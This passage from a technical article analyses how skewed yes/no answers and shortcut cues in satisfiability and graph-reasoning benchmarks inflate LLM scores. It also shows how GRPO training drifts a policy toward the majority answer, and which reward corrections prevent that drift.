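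One would therefore expect a rate below 0.2 and accuracy near 0.5 from a guesser that strongly prefers one verdict. These results don't mean that the model reasons worse than a coin-flipper. If the coin-flipper's 25% counts as chance, GPT-5's chance-corrected scores are 0.72 with 25 variables and 0.13 with 50.

The rate is also lower than accuracy for arithmetical reasons. If a model is right on a share s of the satisfiable formulas and u of the unsatisfiable ones, the rate lies between s + u − 1 (or zero, if that is higher) and the smaller of s and u. If errors on the two formulas in a pair are independent, the rate equals s × u. In a small test with graph-colouring puzzles, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 and a rate of 0.60. Independent errors alone would explain this gap, since 0.77 squared is 0.59, although Zhang and colleagues see it as evidence that ordinary measures overstate reasoning.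 The rate is most useful for exposing a preference for one verdict, which accuracy on balanced pairs hides.

They also translated the pairs into puzzles about covering the edges of a graph and puzzles about packing objects. The models' answers matched those on the original formulas in 75.3% and 80.2% of cases, respectively. This consistency is weak evidence of reasoning, since a model that always answers "satisfiable" would be consistent every time.

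### A length cue in the pairs, and how to remove it

Flipping or replacing a literal keeps the number of clauses the same, but deleting a clause makes the satisfiable formula one clause shorter. This difference doesn't help someone who applies the 4.26 rule, since both formulas are below the threshold, but a model trained on many such pairs could exploit it. With 50 variables and clause-to-variable ratios of 3.5, 3.6 and so on up to 4.0, the unsatisfiable formulas have 175, 180, 185, 190, 195 or 200 clauses. A formula with 174 or 179 clauses must therefore be an edited, satisfiable one. The cue probably had little effect on models that saw each formula on its own without being trained on the pairs.

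Deletion is unnecessary. If deleting a clause makes an unsatisfiable formula satisfiable, flipping a literal in that clause does too, and it leaves the formula's length unchanged. Any assignment that satisfies the remaining clauses must make the deleted clause false, or the original formula would have been satisfiable. All the literals in that clause are then false, so flipping any one of them makes the clause true and satisfies the whole formula.

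Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, generated training formulas in pairs. Their program adds random clauses until the formula becomes unsatisfiable, then negates one literal in the last clause to get a satisfiable partner. They chose this design because a generator can easily produce formulas whose satisfiability is predictable "based only on crude statistics".

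Selsam and colleagues trained their neural network, NeuroSAT, only on verdicts of "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable", but it correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables. It was right on 96% of the unsatisfiable formulas and 73% of the satisfiable ones, which puts its accurate differentiation rate between 0.69 and 0.73. They could also extract a satisfying assignment from the network's internal state for 70% of the satisfiable formulas, which is strong evidence that NeuroSAT was searching for solutions. It also shows that a network can learn to search from one-word verdicts if the training data leave no easier way to predict them.

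### Lopsided scores on SATBench

Satisfiability puzzles written as stories produce the same preference for "satisfiable". *SATBench* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced 2,100 such puzzles. A program samples a formula, and GPT-4o invents a story in which each variable stands for a fact, such as whether a certain musician plays jazz. GPT-4o then writes each clause as a condition in the story, and the task is to decide whether all the conditions can hold together. To catch mistranslations, a language model compares the conditions with the original clauses. A model also translates the story back into a formula, and a solver checks that the answer is unchanged. In a manual check of 100 puzzles, 97% of the clause translations were accurate.

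Satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas are almost equally common. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) counts 1,040 satisfiable and 1,050 unsatisfiable formulas after setting aside 10 satisfiable ones for training. The percentages that Wei and colleagues report are also consistent with equal numbers of each at every difficulty level, so a rough clause count shouldn't help a solver guess whether a formula is satisfiable.

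The formulas average 35.8 variables and 20.6 clauses, or about 0.6 clauses per variable. Random 3-SAT formulas at that ratio are almost always satisfiable, so these formulas are not random 3-SAT, and their contradictions must come from shorter clauses or a deliberately built conflict. The number of one-literal clauses might therefore be a cue to the answer, which is worth checking for anyone training on these puzzles.

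The table shows the accuracy that Wei and colleagues reported in 2025 on the hard puzzles, which have 31 to 50 clauses. A blind guesser's scores on satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles always add up to 100%, because guessing one answer more often raises one score and lowers the other by the same amount. The last column shows how far each model's total exceeds 100%.

| Model | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Sum minus 100 |
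|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.1% | 65.0% | 56.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.4% | 83.6% | 55.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5% | 42.1% | 24.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 87.5% | 17.9% | 5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 18.9% | 0.0 |
| Average of 22 models | 67.3% | 39.3% | 6.6 |

GPT-4o scored 81.1% on satisfiable puzzles and 18.9% on unsatisfiable ones, exactly what a guesser would score by answering "satisfiable" 81.1% of the time without reading the puzzle. Its score on satisfiable puzzles is therefore no evidence of skill. o4-mini scored 91.1% on satisfiable puzzles and 65.0% on unsatisfiable ones. A guesser who matched its score on satisfiable puzzles would get only 8.9% of the unsatisfiable ones right, so by comparison o4-mini was doing a lot of real solving, although Wei and colleagues describe its 65.0% as close to the random baseline of 50%.

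Newer models score much higher. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, October 2026) reports 93.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, 92.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 56.0% for the older Claude Haiku 4.5 on 525 SATBench puzzles. The remaining SATBench puzzles were used for reinforcement learning. Because the verdicts are evenly split, blind guessing can't score far above 50%, so the two newest models must be solving most of the puzzles. Haiku's 56.0% is harder to interpret because the paper doesn't break scores down by verdict. It could reflect a little skill on both satisfiable and unsatisfiable puzzles, or a strong preference for one verdict combined with some easy successes.

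### Right verdicts without solutions

Wei and colleagues also checked whether models could justify their correct verdicts. For a "satisfiable" verdict, GPT-4o extracted an assignment from the model's reasoning and tested it on each clause. For an "unsatisfiable" verdict, it compared the explanation with a known set of contradictory clauses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the right verdict on 83.0% of satisfiable puzzles but a valid assignment on only 46.1%. On unsatisfiable puzzles, the drop was much smaller, from 66.4% to 61.1%. GPT-4o's mistakes may account for part of the larger drop, since it mainly erred by missing parts of an assignment and so rejecting sound reasoning.

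*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, February 2026) reports a more extreme gap on 2-SAT, in which each clause has at most two literals and a simple program can find the verdict quickly. On one set of satisfiable formulas with ten clauses, Llama 3.3 70B gave the right verdict every time but a valid assignment only 1.7% of the time. On unsatisfiable formulas with 50 clauses, its verdict was right only 11.7% of the time, because it answered "satisfiable" almost regardless of the formula. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss also got every verdict right on the ten-clause set but gave valid assignments for 83.3% of the formulas, a difference between the models that verdict accuracy alone would have missed.

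*The Tell-Tale Trace* (Sourav and Balwani, August 2026), a study of models' written reasoning, found the same preference in several older open models. Llama 3 70B scored 52.6% on satisfiable formulas, where it had to supply a valid assignment, and 15.9% on unsatisfiable ones, where it only had to give the verdict. On the unsatisfiable formulas, 80.0% of its answers were wrong "satisfiable" verdicts. The Qwen3 models solved nearly all the unsatisfiable formulas. Qwen3-14B also solved more than 90% of the satisfiable formulas at every difficulty level, so its success wasn't just due to a preference for "unsatisfiable".

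On the formulas it got wrong, Llama mostly tried out assignments and did little to look for contradictions. Sourav and Balwani therefore wrote a prompt that told it to split the problem into cases, follow the consequences of each case and look for a contradiction. Accuracy rose from 13.3% to 85.0% with this prompt, whereas simply asking Llama to try again gave 10.0%.

The striking improvement may not all come from better reasoning. The new prompt also told the model that the formula might be unsatisfiable and to try to prove this, and every formula in the experiment was unsatisfiable. A model that simply answered "unsatisfiable" more often would also have improved. Running the same prompt on matched pairs of satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas would separate the two explanations, because a shift toward that answer would lose as many correct answers on the satisfiable formulas as it gained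 on the unsatisfiable ones.

### Asking for an assignment

A training designer can avoid this problem by asking for an assignment instead of a verdict. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models this way with GRPO in *SATURN*. Every formula in their training set is satisfiable, so a verdict would earn nothing. The reward is 1 for a complete assignment that makes every clause true, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. As with Sudoku, the verifier can check an answer without a stored solution.

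Guessing a satisfying assignment almost never works on large formulas. A fixed assignment, such as making every variable true, satisfies a random formula with L three-literal clauses with probability (7/8)ᴸ. For 75 variables and 3.5 clauses per variable, this is less than one in a trillion, even though answering "satisfiable" would almost always be right.

SATURN's training puzzles are much smaller, and guessing still often works on the easiest ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started with five variables and five clauses. Setting every variable to true satisfies about (7/8)⁵, or 51%, of these formulas, compared with the model's score of 36.7% before training. Liu and colleagues moved the model on to harder puzzles once its accuracy exceeded 50%, so a policy that always answered "all true" would probably have advanced too. After two rounds of training, the model scored 70.3%, or 0.39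 on a scale where "all true" scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

A slightly better guessing strategy would give each variable the value that makes most of its occurrences true, without checking whether the result satisfies every clause. By a rough calculation, this solves about 90% of the five-clause puzzles, well above the trained model's success rate. The small model's gains on these puzzles are therefore poor evidence that it learned to search.

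The evidence is better for the 7-billion-parameter model, whose training started with formulas of five variables and 13 clauses. The fixed assignment satisfies only about 18% of those formulas, and following each variable's more common sign satisfies about half. The model scored 53.9% before training and 89.5% after, so it must have learned a better method than either way of guessing. On puzzles with 15 clauses, which are harder to guess, it improved from 39.3% to 85.4%. Its average on mathematics, science and programming tests also rose, from 61.7 to 63.4.

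With this approach, the model never trains on unsatisfiable formulas. A satisfying assignment is a certificate, or evidence that a program can check, but most unsatisfiable formulas have no equally short certificate. The model has to prove that no assignment works, and the proof can be very long. Training only on satisfiable formulas could even strengthen the tendency, seen in Llama and GPT-4o, to answer as if a solution exists.

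## Yes/no questions about graphs: when random graphs nearly always say yes

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with lines, called edges, between some pairs of them. The nodes could stand for people and the edges for friendships. Graphs suit puzzle generators because a program can generate them at random, write them as lists of edges and answer most questions about them quickly. Three common yes/no questions are whether the graph contains a cycle (a route that returns to its starting point without using an edge twice), whether some route connects two given nodes, and whether an edge joins two given nodes.

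The usual generator follows the Erdős–Rényi model. It takes a number of nodes, n, and an edge probability, p, then adds an edge between each pair of nodes with probability p. A standard algorithm computes the correct answer.

### How skewed the answers are

With 15 nodes there are 105 pairs, so at p = 0.3 the generator adds 31.5 edges on average. A graph without a cycle can have at most 14, because each edge must join two separate pieces, and after 14 joins all 15 nodes are connected, so any further edge creates a cycle. Only about one random graph in 19,000 has 14 edges or fewer, and most of those contain a cycle too. A model that always answers "yes" to the cycle question is therefore almost never wrong.

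When two nodes are not connected, it is usually because one of them has no edges. Each node has a 0.7¹⁴, or 0.68%, chance of having none, and the chance that at least one of the two has none is about 1.35%. Small groups of nodes cut off from the rest add less than 0.1 percentage points to the chance that the two are not connected, so they are connected about 98.6% of the time. If the question is instead whether two nodes share an edge, the answer is "yes" only 30% of the time, and always answering "no" scores 70%.

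Adding nodes to make the puzzles harder, without changing p, makes the first two questions easier to guess. With 30 nodes, the chance that two nodes are not connected falls from 1.4% to less than 0.01%.

### Majority baselines and model scores

*Talk like a Graph* (Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, 2023) reports majority baselines for its question set, GraphQA. Its random graphs have 5 to 20 nodes, and the generator picks a new edge probability between 0 and 1 for each graph. This makes the answers nearly even when the question is whether two nodes share an edge, with "no" correct 53.96% of the time. Always answering "yes" to whether a graph contains a cycle is correct 81.96% of the time, because only graphs with a low edge probability are likely to lack one.

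Without worked examples, Google's PaLM 62B scored below the majority guess on both questions. It answered the cycle question correctly for 91.7% of complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, but for only 5.9% of path graphs, which are single lines of nodes with no cycle. These figures add up to 97.6%. Answering yes at the same rate on both kinds of graph would give a total of 100%, so the model showed no sign of telling them apart.

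Fatemi and colleagues report that accuracy on path graphs rose to 19.7% when the prompt included worked examples, some with a cycle and some without. But accuracy on complete graphs fell to 69.3%, so the sum of the two dropped to 89%. A smaller model, Flan-PaLM 2 XXS, scored 20.8% on the cycle question without examples and 82.6% with them. Always answering "no" would score 18% and always answering "yes" 82%, so the examples probably changed which answer the model usually gave and taught it little about cycles.

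*Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports later scores on GraphQA. The table adds scores corrected for chance, on which always guessing the most common answer gets 0. The correction assumes that the mix of answers had not changed. GraphWiz is a language model fine-tuned on graph problems, and Simple-RTC is a method that uses code.

| Model | Cycle question | Corrected | Edge question | Corrected |
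|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | 76.0% | −0.33 | 44.5% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.6% | 0.59 | 87.0% | 0.72 |
| GraphWiz | 95.4% | 0.75 | 61.4% | 0.16 |
| Simple-RTC | 99.0% | 0.94 | 100% | 1 |

GraphWiz's score on the cycle question looks good even after correction, but a stronger guesser could match it. This guesser answers "yes" if a graph has at least as many edges as nodes and "no" otherwise. The "yes" answers are always right, since a graph with that many edges must have a cycle. A "no" can be wrong, but most graphs with fewer edges than nodes have no cycle. Only about 21% of GraphQA's graphs are in this group when the edge probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, because every possible number of edges is then equally likely too. By a rough calculation, the guesser is right about 95% of the time.

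GraphWiz gave the correct number of nodes for only 13.0% of the graphs, so it probably wasn't making this comparison explicitly. It could still have used the length of the edge list.

### Node mentions and direct edges

*Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced the NLGraph benchmark, which has equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers to its cycle and connectivity questions. A model that always gives the same answer therefore scores 50% on these questions. Without examples in the prompt, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored exactly 50.00% on the cycle questions at all three difficulty levels, which suggests that it gave the same answer every time.

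The same model did better on connectivity, scoring 71% without examples and up to 87% with more elaborate prompts. Wang and colleagues suspected that the model was counting how often the text mentioned each node. A node with many edges appears often in the edge list and is also more likely to be connected to any other node.

To test this, they built two sets of 120 questions in which the cue points to the wrong answer. In the chain set, each graph consists of separate lines of nodes, and the question is about the two ends of one line. These are connected, but each appears only once in the text. In the clique set, each graph consists of separate, densely linked clusters, and the question is about two nodes in different clusters. Both nodes appear often in the text, but they are not connected.

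| Prompt | Ordinary questions | Chain | Clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 74.7% | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Examples with answers | 83.3% | 45.0% | 73.3% |
| Examples with reasoning | 85.3% | 40.8% | 85.0% |
| Instruction to reason, no examples | 66.0% | 92.5% | 52.5% |
| Examples with reasoning, five samples | 82.7% | 44.2% | 83.3% |
| Average | 78.4% | 54.8% | 71.0% |

On average, accuracy fell by 23.6 points on chains and 7.4 points on cliques. The largest drop was 44.5 points on chains, when the prompt included examples with reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model relied on spurious cues.

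The results are good evidence that the model relies on a cue, but the cue may not be node mentions. A model that counted mentions should fail on both sets, yet the tested model did as well on cliques as on ordinary questions when it was given examples that included reasoning. A simple rule that fits better is to answer "yes" if the edge list contains an edge between the two nodes and "no" otherwise. This rule gets every clique question right and fails on any chain with more than two nodes. The model scored 40.8% on chains, so it must sometimes have followed a longer route or guessed "yes". Because every chain answer is "yes" and every clique answer is "no", a general preference for one answer would also raise one score and lower the other. Telling the model to reason, without giving it examples, seems to have had this effect, since it produced the highest score on chains and the lowest on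 cliques.

*Revisiting the Graph Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models* (Dai, Wen and colleagues, 2024) counts the NLGraph questions by type. The two nodes have a direct edge in 137 of the 176 connected pairs at the easy level, 417 of 600 at the medium level and 163 of 340 at the hard level. Since half of all the pairs are not connected, the direct-edge rule scores 89%, 85% and 74%. Wang and colleagues report best scores of 94%, 85% and 83% for text-davinci-003 at these levels. Therefore, only the hard questions give much evidence that the model was following routes of more than one edge.

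### Rebalancing by type of connection

Dai and colleagues sort connected pairs by the number of edges on the shortest route between them. They sort unconnected pairs into three types:

- In a singleton pair, one of the nodes has no edges.
- In an isolated-components pair, both nodes have edges but belong to separate pieces of the graph.
- In an asymmetric pair, which occurs only when edges have a direction, a route leads from the second node to the first but not the other way.

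The standard datasets have very uneven mixes of yes and no answers. In GraphInstruct's smallest undirected graphs, 112 pairs are connected and 5 are not, so always answering "yes" scores 96%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 93% on these questions while getting all five unconnected pairs wrong. In the dataset's smallest directed graphs, 38 pairs are connected and 145 are not, so always answering "no" scores 79%.

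For their own dataset, Dai and colleagues collected 250 connected and 250 unconnected pairs at each of three graph sizes. Each set of 250 connected pairs has 50 for each route length from one to five edges. In undirected graphs, the unconnected pairs are 50 singletons and 200 isolated-components pairs. The direct-edge rule scores only 60% on this dataset because it misses four fifths of the connected pairs.

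Scores fell sharply on the new questions. The table shows accuracy on the largest undirected graphs, with each node's neighbours listed together.

| Model | 1–2 edges | 3–4 edges | 5 edges | Singletons | Isolated components | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 76% | 80% | 98% | 14% | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B | 100% | 100% | 96% | 96% | 20% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 30% | 72% |

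All three models nearly always answered "yes" unless one of the nodes was a singleton, meaning it had no edges. Scores on singletons are high because a model only has to notice that the text never gives the node a neighbour. GPT-4 was right on 99% of connected pairs and 44% of unconnected ones. Those figures add up to 143, compared with 100 for blind guessing, but singletons account for nearly half of GPT-4's correct "no" answers.

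Dai and colleagues also asked for the route itself, which a program can check. When the text listed the edges one at a time, GPT-4 correctly said that a route existed for 90% of the five-edge pairs in the largest undirected graphs but gave a valid route for only 58%. Asking for the route, like asking for a satisfying assignment, makes a "yes" answer much harder to guess, but it doesn't help with "no" answers.

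### Reinforcement learning on graph questions

These models are old, and today's would do far better, but the same kinds of questions are now used for training. In *G1*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO on 50 graph tasks, with 2,000 puzzles for each. At least six of the tasks are yes/no questions, such as whether the graph has a cycle. The graphs are small samples of real networks, and the paper's data section does not describe balancing the "yes" and "no" answers.

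Some of these tasks probably have very skewed answers. One asks whether a directed graph is a tournament, meaning that every pair of nodes has exactly one edge between them. Samples of real networks rarely have this property, so "no" would almost always be correct unless Guo and colleagues added special cases. The answer to the cycle question is probably "yes" more often than "no". The sampling program moves from node to node along edges, so the nodes it collects are connected, and a connected graph has no cycle only if it has exactly one fewer edge than nodes.

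Guessing can't explain most of the improvement, however. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on the 14 easiest tasks rose from 57% to 95%, and only four of those tasks have yes/no answers. If all tasks count equally, the model must have averaged at least 93% on the other ten, even with perfect scores on those four. The other tasks include counting edges and finding minimum spanning trees, where guessing rarely works.

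In *Generalizable LLM Learning of Graph Synthetic Data with Post-training Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train two models on connectivity and shortest-path questions together, with a reward for the final answer and a small bonus for format. Accuracy on connectivity rose from 60% to 95% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 46% to 91% for Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's data section doesn't give the share of "yes" answers, so these gains are hard to interpret on their own. On shortest paths, where guessing is much harder, Qwen improved from 12% to 95% and Llama from less than 1% to 72%, so both learned a good deal about finding routes.

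The same study shows that a connectivity score can reveal little. Some of the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on solved examples, then with GRPO using one of two rewards. The first reward scored only the answer and the format. The second also covered the reasoning and subtracted 2 points for invented edges, more than the 1 point it gave for a correct answer.

| Model after fine-tuning and GRPO | Connectivity | Shortest path |
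|---|---|---|
| Qwen, answer only | 96% | 65% |
| Qwen, reasoning checked | 95% | 99% |
| Llama, answer only | 94% | 24% |
| Llama, reasoning checked | 94% | 93% |

Connectivity scores are almost identical under the two rewards, while shortest-path scores differ by 34 points for Qwen and 69 for Llama. Shortest-path questions are harder, because the model has to compare total weights as well as find a route, so the gap doesn't prove that Llama was guessing about connectivity. But the yes/no task alone would not have shown the large difference in what the models learned under the two rewards.

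### Similar tasks in Reasoning Gym

Several Reasoning Gym tasks raise the same concern. The course-scheduling task asks whether a student can finish every course given a list of prerequisites. The student can do so exactly when the prerequisites contain no loop, so the task is a question about cycles in a graph. The syllogism and circuit tasks also have two possible answers, with the circuit task asking whether a logic circuit outputs 0 or 1. A circuit whose last gate is an "or" with two independent, evenly split inputs usually outputs 1, for the same reason that islanders who say "or" are usually knights.

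"Infeasible" is likely to be a common answer in the grid task `shortest_path` under the default settings that Stojanovski and colleagues list. The grids have 5 to 8 rows and columns. If the generator blocks each cell independently with probability 0.4, the start or the destination has all its neighbours blocked in about a tenth of grids, so "infeasible" is correct at least that often. Longer barriers separate the start from the destination in many more. On very large grids, distant open cells are usually cut off from each other unless more than about 59% of cells are open, and the default of 60% is barely above that threshold.

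### Two ways to balance the answers

The simplest fix is to discard puzzles with the more common answer until both answers are equally common. In *GraphTool-Instruction*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024) balance the answers to their true/false graph tasks while generating the graphs, to avoid "artificially high accuracy rates". They don't mention balancing the answers within each graph size or number of edges.

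Discarding surplus puzzles stops constant guessing from beating chance, but it can make another cue more reliable. Suppose one discards "yes" graphs from GraphQA's cycle questions until half the answers are "no". The accuracy of always guessing "yes" drops from 82% to 50%, but sparseness becomes a more reliable sign of "no". Guessing by comparing the number of edges with the number of nodes improves from about 95% to about 97%, because it is always right on graphs without a cycle, which now make up half the set.

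NLGraph's cycle questions have a related weakness. Wang, Feng and colleagues made the "yes" graphs by adding edges to graphs without cycles, so a long edge list points to "yes". Edge-list length is a weaker clue in their connectivity questions. Dai and colleagues counted an average of about 67 edges in the medium-level graphs for both answers. One graph can supply both a connected and an unconnected pair of nodes, which may be why discarding surplus questions did no harm there.

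Dai and colleagues' own dataset shows that fixing one cue can introduce another. Their largest undirected graphs have about the same number of nodes whether or not the two nodes in the question are connected, but they average 168 edges when the two are connected and 130 when they are not.

A more thorough fix is to balance the answers within each combination of node count and edge count. The generator fixes both counts, then draws random graphs until it has as many with a cycle as without. With 15 nodes, this works only for 3 to 14 edges, because a cycle needs at least 3 edges and any graph with more than 14 must contain one. At 14 edges, only about 2% of random graphs have no cycle, so finding each one takes about 50 attempts, but a program can also build such graphs directly. For connectivity questions, the generator can take one connected and one unconnected pair of nodes from the same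 graph, so that no feature of the whole graph predicts the answer.

Even then, some cues remain. A graph with 15 nodes, 14 edges and no cycle must be in one piece, so if any node is missing from the edge list, the graph has a cycle. A designer can remove this cue too by using matched pairs, as with satisfiability formulas, in which every node has the same number of edges in both graphs. Here is a small example with six nodes:

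- The first graph has the edges AB, BC, CD, DE and EF.
- The second graph has the edges AB, BF, CD, DE and CE.

Both graphs have five edges, and each node appears equally often in both lists. The first is a single line with no cycle, while the second has the cycle C, D, E. The same pair can also test connectivity. A and C are connected through B in the first graph but not connected in the second, and neither graph has a direct edge between them. Anyone who relies on edge counts, node mentions or direct edges gives the same answer to both and gets exactly one right.

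The drawback is that balanced cycle questions can only use sparse graphs. Leaving out dense graphs loses little, because a solver can tell that they contain a cycle by counting their edges and nodes.

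## Training on a yes/no task with unequal answers: drift to the common answer

A model that always answers "yes" scores well on any task where "yes" is usually correct, such as deciding whether a random graph contains a cycle. GRPO can train a model to do this even if it didn't at first. One can calculate the strength of this effect in a simple case.

Suppose "yes" is the correct answer to 80% of the puzzles, and the policy can't solve any of them, so it answers "yes" with probability q whatever the puzzle. Its average reward is 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), which is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and approaches 0.8 as q approaches 1. If training raises q from 0.5 toward 1, accuracy climbs from 50% toward 80%, although the policy has not learned to solve any of the puzzles.

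### The advantages of right and wrong answers

GRPO's advantages take a simple form when the reward is 1 or 0. If k of the G rollouts in a group are correct, the mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

advantage of a correct rollout = √((G − k)/k)

advantage of a wrong rollout = −√(k/(G − k))

*When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) contains a short proof. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to a 2025 paper by Mroueh and proposes weights that don't grow when correct answers are rare. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divide by the sample standard deviation instead of the population standard deviation. In a group of eight, this only makes every advantage about 6% smaller.

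The advantages of the correct rollouts sum to √(k(G − k)), and those of the wrong rollouts sum to −√(k(G − k)).

### Why "yes" wins

For example, a group might have six rollouts that answer "yes" and two that answer "no". If "yes" is correct, each "yes" gets an advantage of +0.58 and each "no" gets −1.73. If "no" is correct, the signs are reversed, so each "yes" gets −0.58 and each "no" gets +1.73. A puzzle whose answer is "no" therefore undoes the effect of one whose answer is "yes".

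The policy ignores the puzzle, so it is as likely to produce a given split, such as six to two, on a "yes" puzzle as on a "no" puzzle. In an average batch of 100 puzzles, the 20 "no" puzzles cancel the effect of 20 "yes" puzzles on q, and the other 60 "yes" puzzles push q up.

The following calculation makes this exact. Measure the policy's preference by its log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). The contribution of a "yes" rollout to the change in log-odds is its advantage times (1 − q), and that of a "no" rollout is its advantage times −q. Averaged over a group with k "yes" answers, the contributions come to √(k(G − k))/G if "yes" is correct and to minus the same amount if "no" is correct. The average push across all puzzles is therefore

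(0.8 − 0.2) × the average of √(k(G − k))/G

If both answers are equally common, the first factor is 0.5 − 0.5, so the average push is zero at every value of q. Chance differences between batches can still move q a little, since one batch may contain more "yes" puzzles than another.

Saying "yes" more often earns more reward, so any method that raises this policy's average reward will raise q, and the drift isn't specific to GRPO. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* shows that GRPO multiplies each problem's gradient by a factor that depends on the policy's success rate, which can turn the overall update away from the direction that raises average reward fastest. Here, the success rate is q on "yes" puzzles and 1 − q on "no" puzzles, and the factor is the same for both, so GRPO pushes in the same direction as a plain policy-gradient method.

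### How the drift slows down

The table gives calculated values for groups of eight rollouts. A mixed group is one that contains both answers.

| Probability of "yes" (q) | Average reward | Mixed groups | Push compared with q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 83% | 73% |
| 0.9 | 74% | 57% | 45% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 34% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 79.4% | 8% | 6% |

Near q = 0.99, about 92% of groups contain eight identical answers and provide no training signal. Learning nearly stops, but the remaining push is still towards "yes". These figures leave out the KL penalty, which many versions of GRPO apply when the policy moves away from its starting point. A strong enough penalty would halt the drift earlier.

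The drift also makes it harder to learn to solve the puzzles later. Learning to solve every puzzle would raise the policy's reward by 50 points at q = 0.5, but by only 20 at q = 1. All 20 points would come from "no" puzzles, where the policy no longer gives the correct answer. When only one of eight rollouts answers "no", that rollout gets an equally large weight whether it is right or wrong, but while the policy is guessing, it is wrong four times as often as it is right.

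Groups without a learning signal can be common even when answers aren't skewed. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports a run with four rollouts per problem in which 69% of the recorded groups produced no gradient. After 200 steps, the model was only 2.9 points better than before training. The run used DrGRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Giving every correct rollout +1 and every wrong one −1, without comparing rollouts, led to a final score 45.4 points higher than DrGRPO's. With eight rollouts per problem, the difference was much smaller, 85.8% against 81.7%.

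This remedy would not prevent the drift on the yes/no task. Every group would produce an update, but four in five updates would still make "yes" more likely. By the same calculation as before, the average push on the log-odds of "yes" would be 0.6 × 2q(1 − q), which is positive for every q between 0 and 1.

### Rewards that make no difference

If a puzzle has only two possible answers, subtracting the guesser's expected score from the reward has no effect on standard GRPO, and neither does giving a larger reward for the rare answer. A designer might try either change to remove the advantage of guessing.

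To see why, suppose a correct answer earns a reward of a and a wrong one earns b, where a is larger than b. With k correct rollouts out of G, the mean reward is b + (a − b)k/G and the standard deviation is (a − b)√(k(G − k))/G. A correct rollout's reward exceeds the mean by (a − b)(G − k)/G. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels a − b and leaves √((G − k)/k), as before. Wang and colleagues get the same formula from rewards of +1 and −1.

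The values of a and b can even differ between puzzles, because each group contains answers to only one puzzle. Suppose a correct "no" earns 4, a correct "yes" earns 1 and wrong answers earn nothing. The rewards in a group for a "no" puzzle are then 4 and 0, and standardising them gives the same values as standardising 1 and 0. The policy would therefore drift to "yes" exactly as fast as if every correct answer earned 1, although the reward chart would look different.

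Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) encountered the same cancellation in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*. They want to multiply the reward for a correct answer by a factor that is larger on hard problems. With rewards of 1 and 0, GRPO's standardisation removes this factor, but methods that subtract only the mean preserve it.

The cancellation requires a group to have only two different rewards. If the task has three possible answers or lets the model abstain, a group can have three different rewards, and changing the distances between them changes the advantages.

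### Corrections that survive

If the algorithm subtracts the group mean but skips the division, one way to stop the drift is to give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtract the fraction of all puzzles that have the given answer. With "yes" correct for 80% of puzzles, this subtracts 0.8 for every "yes" and 0.2 for every "no". The table shows the resulting rewards.

| Correct answer | Reward for "yes" | Reward for "no" | Gap | Share of puzzles | Gap × share |
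|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| "No" | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.32 |

Without the division, the push from a group is proportional to the gap between the two rewards. The "no" puzzles are a quarter as common as the "yes" puzzles, but their push is four times as strong, so the average push on a blind policy, also calculated, is zero for every q. A reward of 4 for a correct "no" and 1 for a correct "yes" would balance the pushes too, but a policy that always gave the same answer would still get an average reward of 0.8.

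When the frequency of the given answer is subtracted from the reward, always giving the same answer averages zero. If 80% of the correct answers are "yes", always answering "yes" averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and always answering "no" also averages 0. A perfect solver averages 0.32. Blind guessing averages zero for any number of possible answers, because a guess of answer i is correct with probability pᵢ and has pᵢ subtracted from its reward. An average reward clearly above zero therefore can't come from blind guessing, although a model could still get it by using a cue such as the length of the puzzle.

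However, hard puzzles contribute less to training without the division by the standard deviation. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that a puzzle the policy solves with probability p has an effective weight of √(p(1 − p)) in GRPO, but p(1 − p) when the algorithm only subtracts the mean. A puzzle with a 10% success rate therefore has 60% of the weight of one with a 50% success rate in GRPO, but only 36% without the division.

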